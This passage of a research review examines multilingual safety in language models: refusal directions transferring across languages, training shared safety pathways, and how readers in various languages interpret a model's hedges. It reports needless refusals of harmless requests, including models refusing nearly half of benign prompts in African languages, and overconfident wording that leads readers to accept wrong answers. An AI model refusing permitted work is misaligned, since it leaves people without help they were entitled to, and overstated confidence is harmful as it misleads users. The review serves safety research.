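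Ivanova also measured how strongly a direction from one language affects refusal in another, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the largest possible effect. The English direction scored at least 0.8 in every language. The Bashkir and Tajik directions scored about zero or below in both Bashkir and Tajik, so neither controlled refusal even in its own language. A direction taken from a language in which the model rarely refuses may contain little information about refusal.

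The study concludes that transfer depends on how well safety training already works in the source language. Its results mostly support this, but the Tajik direction still scored about 0.6 in Belarusian when recalculated from the reported rates. The evidence also comes from one model and from machine translations that no native speaker checked.

These results partly reconcile the two earlier studies. Refusal directions are similar across languages in which the model already refuses reliably, but it does not refuse reliably in most of the four African languages. The choice of layer may matter too. The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one around layers 35 to 40, well after layer 30, where Ivanova took the English direction. Measurements at a single layer, such as those in the table above, could miss a signal that appears at other layers.

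Signs of doubt may transfer differently, since Xiao and colleagues' probes for false premises transferred better from Khmer than from English. A language in which a model behaves poorly can therefore still be a good source for detecting a problem, even if it is a poor one for controlling the model's response.

### Recognising harm without refusing

A model can fail to refuse a harmful prompt because it doesn't detect the harm, or because it detects the harm but answers anyway. Wang and colleagues favour the first explanation. They found that the hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts were less clearly separated in other languages than in English. But by their measure, Llama separated the two groups better in Yoruba than in German, although it refused much more reliably in German.

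*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) supports the second explanation. It reports that models refused harmful prompts less often in lower-resource languages, even though harmfulness could still be read from their hidden states. The harmfulness scores were lower in those languages, but in several cases they still separated harmful from harmless prompts well.

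Suppose a model refuses requests whose harmfulness score is above 1, and that in English, harmful requests score about 2 and harmless ones about 0. In another language, they score about 0.8 and −0.2. The scores separate harmful from harmless requests perfectly in both languages, but the model refuses nothing in the second. The same problem arises when a confidence threshold chosen in English is applied to another language, except that here the threshold is inside the model.

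Adding the refusal direction raises every score by the same amount. An increase of 0.5 would bring the harmful requests to 1.3 and the harmless ones to 0.3. The study found that such an increase restored refusals in Qwen2.5-7B, and that lower-resource languages needed a larger one. But if the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap, a larger increase will also make the model refuse some harmless requests.

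Models can similarly fail to act on signs of their own ignorance. In tests by Aijaz and colleagues, Gemma-4-12B failed in this way more often in English than in Arabic, so the problem is not limited to languages with little training text.

### What affects transfer

In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies selected from about 1,500. Seven of these researchers also worked on the study of four African languages, so the two works are not independent.

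The reviewed studies most often attribute differences in safety between languages to how much text in each language the model saw in pre-training, the first stage of training. Safety training helps most in languages that this stage covered well. *LSR* (2026), a safety test for West African languages, cites an earlier finding that training on human preferences reduced harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages and 20% in low-resource ones. The number of speakers is a poor guide to coverage. Yoruba has 47 million native speakers and Belarusian 5 million, but the model in Ivanova's study refused more reliably in Belarusian.

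A second factor is how the model divides words into tokens. It may split words in an uncommon script, or words that take many endings, into fragments that carry little meaning. This makes both harmful requests and ordinary questions harder to recognise.

Later training can also disturb refusals that a model has already learned, even when the new text is harmless. A developer who adapts a model to a local language, as in the Nigerian maternal health project, should therefore retest its refusals. Its confidence may also need retesting, since the detector that Alansari and colleagues trained in English failed in Arabic for two models built for Arabic.

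The quality of translated training data matters as well as its quantity. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi study in which 40,000 carefully filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. They also note that African languages have few safety tests of their own, so developers often can't tell whether a remedy works in them.

### Training the shared pathways

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, tried to strengthen the parts of a model that support refusal in more than one language. Their method has four steps:

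1. For each language, find the neurons (single numbers inside a layer) that contribute most to refusing harmful requests, and leave out those that are also important for harmless ones.
2. Link neurons in neighbouring layers that tend to be active together, or where a change in one changes the other. These links form the language's safety pathways.
3. Identify the pathways that the language shares with English.
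4. Train the model on harmful requests with safe replies, in English and in translation, but update only the parameters on the English pathways.

This changes less than 1% of the model's parameters. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the models answered in two test sets. The averages cover English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili.

| Model and language | AdvBench-x, before | AdvBench-x, after | MultiJail, before | MultiJail, after |
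|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, Swahili | 5.2 | 0.0 | 14.6 | 2.9 |
| Gemma 2, average | 3.8 | 0.2 | 12.3 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1, Swahili | 48.6 | 1.4 | 37.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1, average | 24.4 | 1.0 | 34.9 | 4.6 |

The choice of pathways mattered more in Gemma 2 than in Llama. In a test over 12 languages, training the safety pathways reduced Llama's harmful answers on MultiJail from 31.9% to 5.0%, while training the same number of randomly chosen pathways reduced them to 9.0%. Most of Llama's improvement therefore came from the training examples. In Gemma 2, training the safety pathways reduced harmful answers from 10.9% to 2.5%, while training random pathways reduced them only to 9.6%.

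Miao and colleagues also explain when training in English should help another language. For a small training step,

change in the other language's error ≈ −η · (g_other · g_English + α · |g_other|²)

Here η is the step size, and each g is the gradient, which describes how the error in a language changes with the shared pathways. The weight α is the amount of training in the other language. The first term reduces the error only if similar changes to the model reduce the error in both languages. The second term can never increase the error, so examples in the other language help even when English examples do not.

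The results fit this account. Training on English examples alone cut Gemma 2's rate of harmful answers on MultiJail from 12.3% to 3.9%, and adding the translated examples cut it to 2.3%. Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 23.4% of the requests after English-only training and 8.3% after training with translations. The study gives Qwen3's starting rate as 15.2% in one place and 28.1% in another, so it is unclear whether English-only training helped that model.

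Training in several languages also helped in languages it left out. In tests that excluded one language at a time, Gemma 2's harmful answers in the excluded languages fell from an average of 10.1% to 3.9%, and in Nepali from 13.7% to 2.9%. But Gemma 2 already refused most harmful requests in these languages, so the tests don't show what would happen in a language such as Twi, where the refusal signal is very weak.

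The formula does not depend on what the training teaches, so it should also apply to training for honest confidence. English examples would make a model's confidence in Swahili more honest only to the extent that both languages need similar changes. Park and colleagues found limited gains in Chinese, Korean and Spanish after training self-knowledge in English. Those gains are consistent with the languages needing partly similar changes, but the study did not measure that similarity.

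### Needless refusals

A model that refused everything would give no harmful answers, so a remedy also has to be tested on harmless requests. Miao and colleagues used XSTest, a set of English questions that sound alarming but are safe to answer, such as how to kill a computer process. After their training, the rate of needless refusals fell from 0.8% to 0.4% in Gemma 2 and from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama 3.1, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3-8B.

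Outside English, needless refusals were measured only on exam questions, where the rate stayed below 0.6% in all three models. Few exam questions sound dangerous, so this result is weak evidence of how the models would respond to a worried parent asking in Swahili how many tablets could harm a child.

Other evidence suggests that needless refusals are common in some models. *TukaBench* (2026) tested harmless prompts in English and six African languages, and models often refused nearly half of them. The study suggests that models react to individual words that sound unsafe rather than to the meaning of the sentence. The clearest difference between languages was that models gave more irrelevant or incoherent replies in the African languages than in English.

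The direction of the error also varies by model, which a single safety score could hide. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports that, outside English, Llama-3.1-8B refused too few harmful requests, while Qwen2.5-7B refused too many harmless ones in all 11 languages tested.

A health service can mistake a needless refusal for an abstention, a reply that the question is beyond the model's competence, because both leave the patient without an answer. Better training may be enough to fix refusals of harmless questions, but questions beyond the model's competence should go to a nurse. A test in Swahili should therefore include harmless questions with alarming words, some that the model can answer and some that it can't. Swahili speakers should record whether each reply is an answer, a refusal, an abstention or irrelevant.

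## Do readers take a stated doubt as the model means it?

A warning protects a patient only if it changes what she does. A model might write "probably" in answers that are right half the time, while its readers take the word to mean an 80% chance of being right. Models use such phrases differently in different languages, and readers also understand them differently, so a hedge that readers interpret correctly in English may mislead them in another language.

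### What hedges mean to different readers

Readers disagree about how likely even common words make something sound. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people took "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, averaging 42%. The same phrase suggests a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe, so "possibly a cold" and "possibly malaria" may not convey the same chance. The systematic review *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reports an average of 10% for "rare" and 84% for "very likely", also with wide variation.

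Languages also differ in how often and how strongly their speakers hedge. According to linguistic research summarised in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), English and French speakers mostly use moderate phrases such as "I'm pretty sure", German and Mandarin speakers use more strong ones, and Japanese speakers routinely use weak ones such as "maybe". Terranova and colleagues note that weak phrases help Japanese speakers avoid sounding too assertive, so a Japanese "I think" may express politeness more than doubt.

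Translation adds errors of its own. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change translated "unlikely" into Chinese with a word that literally means "impossible". In *Lost in translation?*, Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013) asked Chinese students what probability the word implied, and 51% answered zero. Students also misread phrases that were translated correctly. The median Chinese reading of "likely" was 50%, far below what the panel intended. Only 6% of the Chinese students ranked the panel's seven phrases in the intended order, compared with 37% of British students.

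In *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (2022), Rakotondravony, Ding and Harrison asked 50 speakers each of Arabic, English, French, German and Mandarin to match 18 phrases to grids of coloured tiles. The phrases did not match one-to-one across languages. For a grid showing a 40% chance, Arabic speakers used 15 phrases and Mandarin speakers used 7. Speakers of different languages chose similar words for chances above 80% but varied more at middle and low values, where a warning matters most.

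### Strong wording and reliance

Rathi and colleagues studied how models word their confidence and how people respond. They gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, all released in 2024, the same 7,494 exam questions in five languages, and prompted them to add a phrase expressing certainty to each answer. Speakers of each language then rated GPT-4o's phrases as weak, moderate or strong. GPT-4o largely followed the way speakers of each language usually express certainty. Raters judged 59% of its Japanese phrases weak, and judged 80% of its Mandarin phrases and 42% of its English phrases strong.

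To measure reliance, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. They saw only the beginning of a reply to each question, such as "It is most likely", and chose either to use the AI's response or to look up the answer later. The researchers left Mandarin out of this test because the models wrote too few weak phrases in it.

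The last column of the table is GPT-4o's error rate multiplied by the reliance rate. Rathi and colleagues use this product to estimate how often a reader would accept a strongly worded answer that is wrong. All figures are percentages.

| Language | Strongly worded answers that were wrong, GPT-4o | Strongly worded answers that were wrong, Llama-3.1-8B | Strongly worded replies that people chose to use | Estimated risk, GPT-4o |
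|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.3 | 38.0 | 66.3 | 7.5 |
| French | 16.0 | 62.7 | 54.5 | 8.7 |
| German | 15.4 | 76.8 | 61.9 | 9.6 |
| Japanese | 14.9 | 69.6 | 78.9 | 11.7 |
| Mandarin | 18 | – | not tested | – |

Llama-3.1-8B got 77% of its German answers wrong, and the share was the same among those it worded strongly, so strong wording didn't help German readers judge whether an answer was right. GPT-4o's wording was somewhat informative in English, where it got 11% of the questions it answered in strong terms wrong, compared with 19% of all questions. This comparison is rough because GPT-4o added a usable phrase to only 29% of its English answers and the researchers left out the rest.

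The same bilingual people were more willing to use a reply in Japanese than in English, even though the model hedges more in Japanese. This was true whether the phrase expressed weak or strong confidence. Rathi and colleagues suggest that readers discount hedges in a language where hedging is routine. That could explain the greater reliance on weak phrases, but reliance on strong phrases rose too, so people may also have trusted the Japanese replies more in general.

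The estimated risk applies only to strongly worded answers and doesn't account for how often a model gives them. GPT-4o worded most of its Japanese answers weakly, so the risk per Japanese answer may be lower than the figure in the table, unless readers also accept many of the weakly worded errors. The estimate also combines error rates on exam questions with reliance measured on geography questions, where people could look up the answer without penalty.

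People relied even more on replies that didn't mention confidence than on those that expressed strong confidence. Readers therefore seem to treat a plain statement as certain, and models usually answer in plain statements unless prompted otherwise.

### How native speakers read the same levels of doubt

Terranova and colleagues measured how readers interpret an AI's stated confidence, not how they act on it. GPT-5 mini wrote answers at four levels of confidence in seven languages, and about ten native speakers per language rated 80 of them. For each answer, the raters used two sliders to mark the lowest and highest chance of being right that the AI seemed to express.

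The researchers then fitted a distribution to each phrase. They used the beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1. If reader i marks a range from lᵢ to uᵢ, and F(x) is the share of the curve's area below x, then

area in reader i's range = F(uᵢ) − F(lᵢ)

They chose the curve that maximised the sum of the logarithms of these areas, so that as much of the curve as possible fell within the readers' ranges. The more readers differ in how they understand a phrase, the wider its curve. The table shows the average lower and upper ends of the ranges and how often readers split into groups whose ranges did not overlap.

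| Language | Average lowest chance | Average highest chance | Phrases that split readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 37% | 61% | 4% |
| English | 39% | 61% | 14% |
| French | 37% | 63% | 5% |
| Hindi | 39% | 68% | 13% |
| Italian | 47% | 69% | 14% |
| Japanese | 34% | 60% | 25% |
| Chinese | 41% | 66% | 1% |

Speakers of different languages differed most in how they read the most and least certain phrases. Italian and Hindi speakers read the least certain phrases as more confident than other readers did, so a strong warning in those languages may sound mild. Japanese speakers read the most certain phrases as less confident. They also disagreed among themselves about double hedges, such as a sentence meaning "I can't assert it, but it may be A", which some took to mean almost no chance and others a moderate one.

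These differences may come from the phrases as well as the readers. GPT-5 mini wrote the phrases separately in each language, so its least certain Italian phrases may have been stronger than its English ones. Either way, the phrase fails to convey to the user the doubt that the model was told to express. The study may also understate disagreement, because it excluded people who gave a clearly uncertain phrase a chance above 60%, or a clearly certain one a chance below 40%. This removed three of the ten Hindi speakers, who may have been careless or understood the phrases differently.

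### Hedges compared with other measures

Terranova and colleagues used these ratings to convert a model's hedges into numbers. Software compared each new hedge with the rated phrases and averaged the values of the most similar ones. On multiple-choice questions, token probability was the best calibrated measure, followed by self-consistency, hedges and stated percentages. The stated percentages tended to be multiples of five, and models sometimes stated less than 25% confidence in an answer chosen from four options.

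Asking for a hedge also made the token probabilities less well calibrated. Their ECE was 0.11 with a plain prompt and 0.28 when the model had to express its confidence in words too. A developer who wants both the hedge and the token probability should get the probability from a separate, plain prompt.

In written answers, hedges were better calibrated than token probability (ECE 0.49 versus 0.54), but both were very poorly calibrated. The AUROC was only 0.56 for hedges and 0.55 for token probability, so even a reader who understood the hedges perfectly could barely use them to tell right answers from wrong ones.

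Training models to follow instructions made token probability and self-consistency better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but worsened their calibration. The training improved the calibration of hedges and stated percentages. The researchers attribute this improvement to models following the requested format better.

### A number or a word?

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) reports that models trained to state their uncertainty in numbers did about as well as those trained to use words. The choice between the two can therefore depend on what readers understand.

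Numbers are more exact than words, but people may not know what the numbers refer to. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?*. Some took "85% confident" to mean an 85% chance that the answer was right, and others thought 85% of the answer was accurate. One took high confidence to mean the AI had already checked its answer, which would give her less reason to check it herself.

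The researchers then showed 5,151 US adults a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. Percentages (85% or 30%) did not make this difference any clearer than labels did, although people initially trusted answers with percentages least. Each person saw a single screenshot and had nothing at stake, so a patient might respond more strongly to a warning about her own medicine.

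Combining words with numbers looks more promising. In a study of the climate panel's phrases in 24 countries, summarised by Fordham University, adding numbers doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme phrases and made interpretations more similar across languages. Rakotondravony and colleagues note that numbers can seem more precise than they are, and that frequencies tend to help people who are less comfortable with numbers. A reply could therefore read, "This is probably right, but about 3 in 10 answers like this are wrong."

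That sentence is misleading unless the figure is accurate. Models' stated percentages were close to chance at ranking answers in African languages, and Aya's hardly varied in low-resource languages. A service would therefore first have to replace these percentages with error rates measured in each language.

### The model's language or the reader's?

Using English hedges for everyone would not remove the differences in how readers interpret them. Doupnik and Richter (2003), in *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions*, compared how American and German-speaking accountants interpreted terms from accounting standards. Some of the German speakers read the terms in German and others in English. Translation explained some of the differences, but the readers' own language and culture affected more of the terms.

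Models may not adapt on their own to how readers interpret probability words. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched human readings of some English probability words but not others, and that they also diverged when the context was Chinese. These models are old, but a developer can't assume that newer ones are free of the problem without testing them.

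It would be safer to start with the probability and look for a phrase that local readers understand to mean it. To convey a 50% chance in Hindi, a service should choose a phrase that Hindi speakers take to mean about 50%, even if the literal English translation sounds stronger or weaker.

### A general disclaimer or a specific reason?

General disclaimers have had little measurable effect. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a trial in which 186 medical students were given ambiguous cases and advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that contradicted their diagnoses. Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from below 0.5 to above 2, so the trial can't rule out a sizeable effect. Students rarely took the advice even without the warning, so the warning could not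 have lowered that rate by much.

Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, surveyed 52 people and found that the position of a disclaimer had no significant effect. Some respondents took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more. This is weak evidence, because people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer.

Some AI companies have stopped giving medical disclaimers. Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher quoted in O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, expects this to make people worry less about false advice. He could be right even if the warning had no effect on the medical students in the trial, because patients may be less sceptical than those students.

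Signs of a particular problem can work better. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. But detailed warnings can also backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found in experiments that marking doubt on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often, and that marking doubt about the relations between parts of an answer made them check outside sources less.

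Patients can also act on a specific reason for doubt. A patient who reads "I'm not sure which medicine you mean. Please send a photo of the packet" can send the photo and get a better answer, whereas "I can make mistakes" gives them nothing to act on. None of these studies tested reasons of this kind.

### The cost of too many warnings

If every answer has a hedge, readers can only trust all the answers less or ignore the hedges. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier work in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate.

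In the invented example of 100 English questions, 17 of the 20 errors were among the 40 answers with lower confidence. If the model hedged only those 40, a reader who checked a hedged answer would find an error 43% of the time. If it hedged all 100, the reader would find an error 20% of the time and have less reason to keep checking.

Too few warnings can also reduce trust. When Warren and colleagues told people whether the chatbot had been right, trust fell more on average among those who had seen a high-confidence indicator. They suggest that indicators should lean towards caution, but a hedge on nearly every answer would not help readers choose which ones to check.

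### Readers of low-resource languages

Neither Rathi and colleagues nor Terranova and colleagues tested a low-resource language, partly because crowdworkers were easiest to find for well-resourced languages. A Kenyan health service therefore can't learn from their results how its patients understand *labda* (Swahili for "perhaps").

Terranova and colleagues paid only £980 for the ratings in all seven languages, and a service could give the same slider task to some of its own users to find out how they interpret stated doubt. It would also have to measure what patients do, for example by sending two randomly assigned groups different wordings of the same warning and counting how many people in each group contact a nurse.
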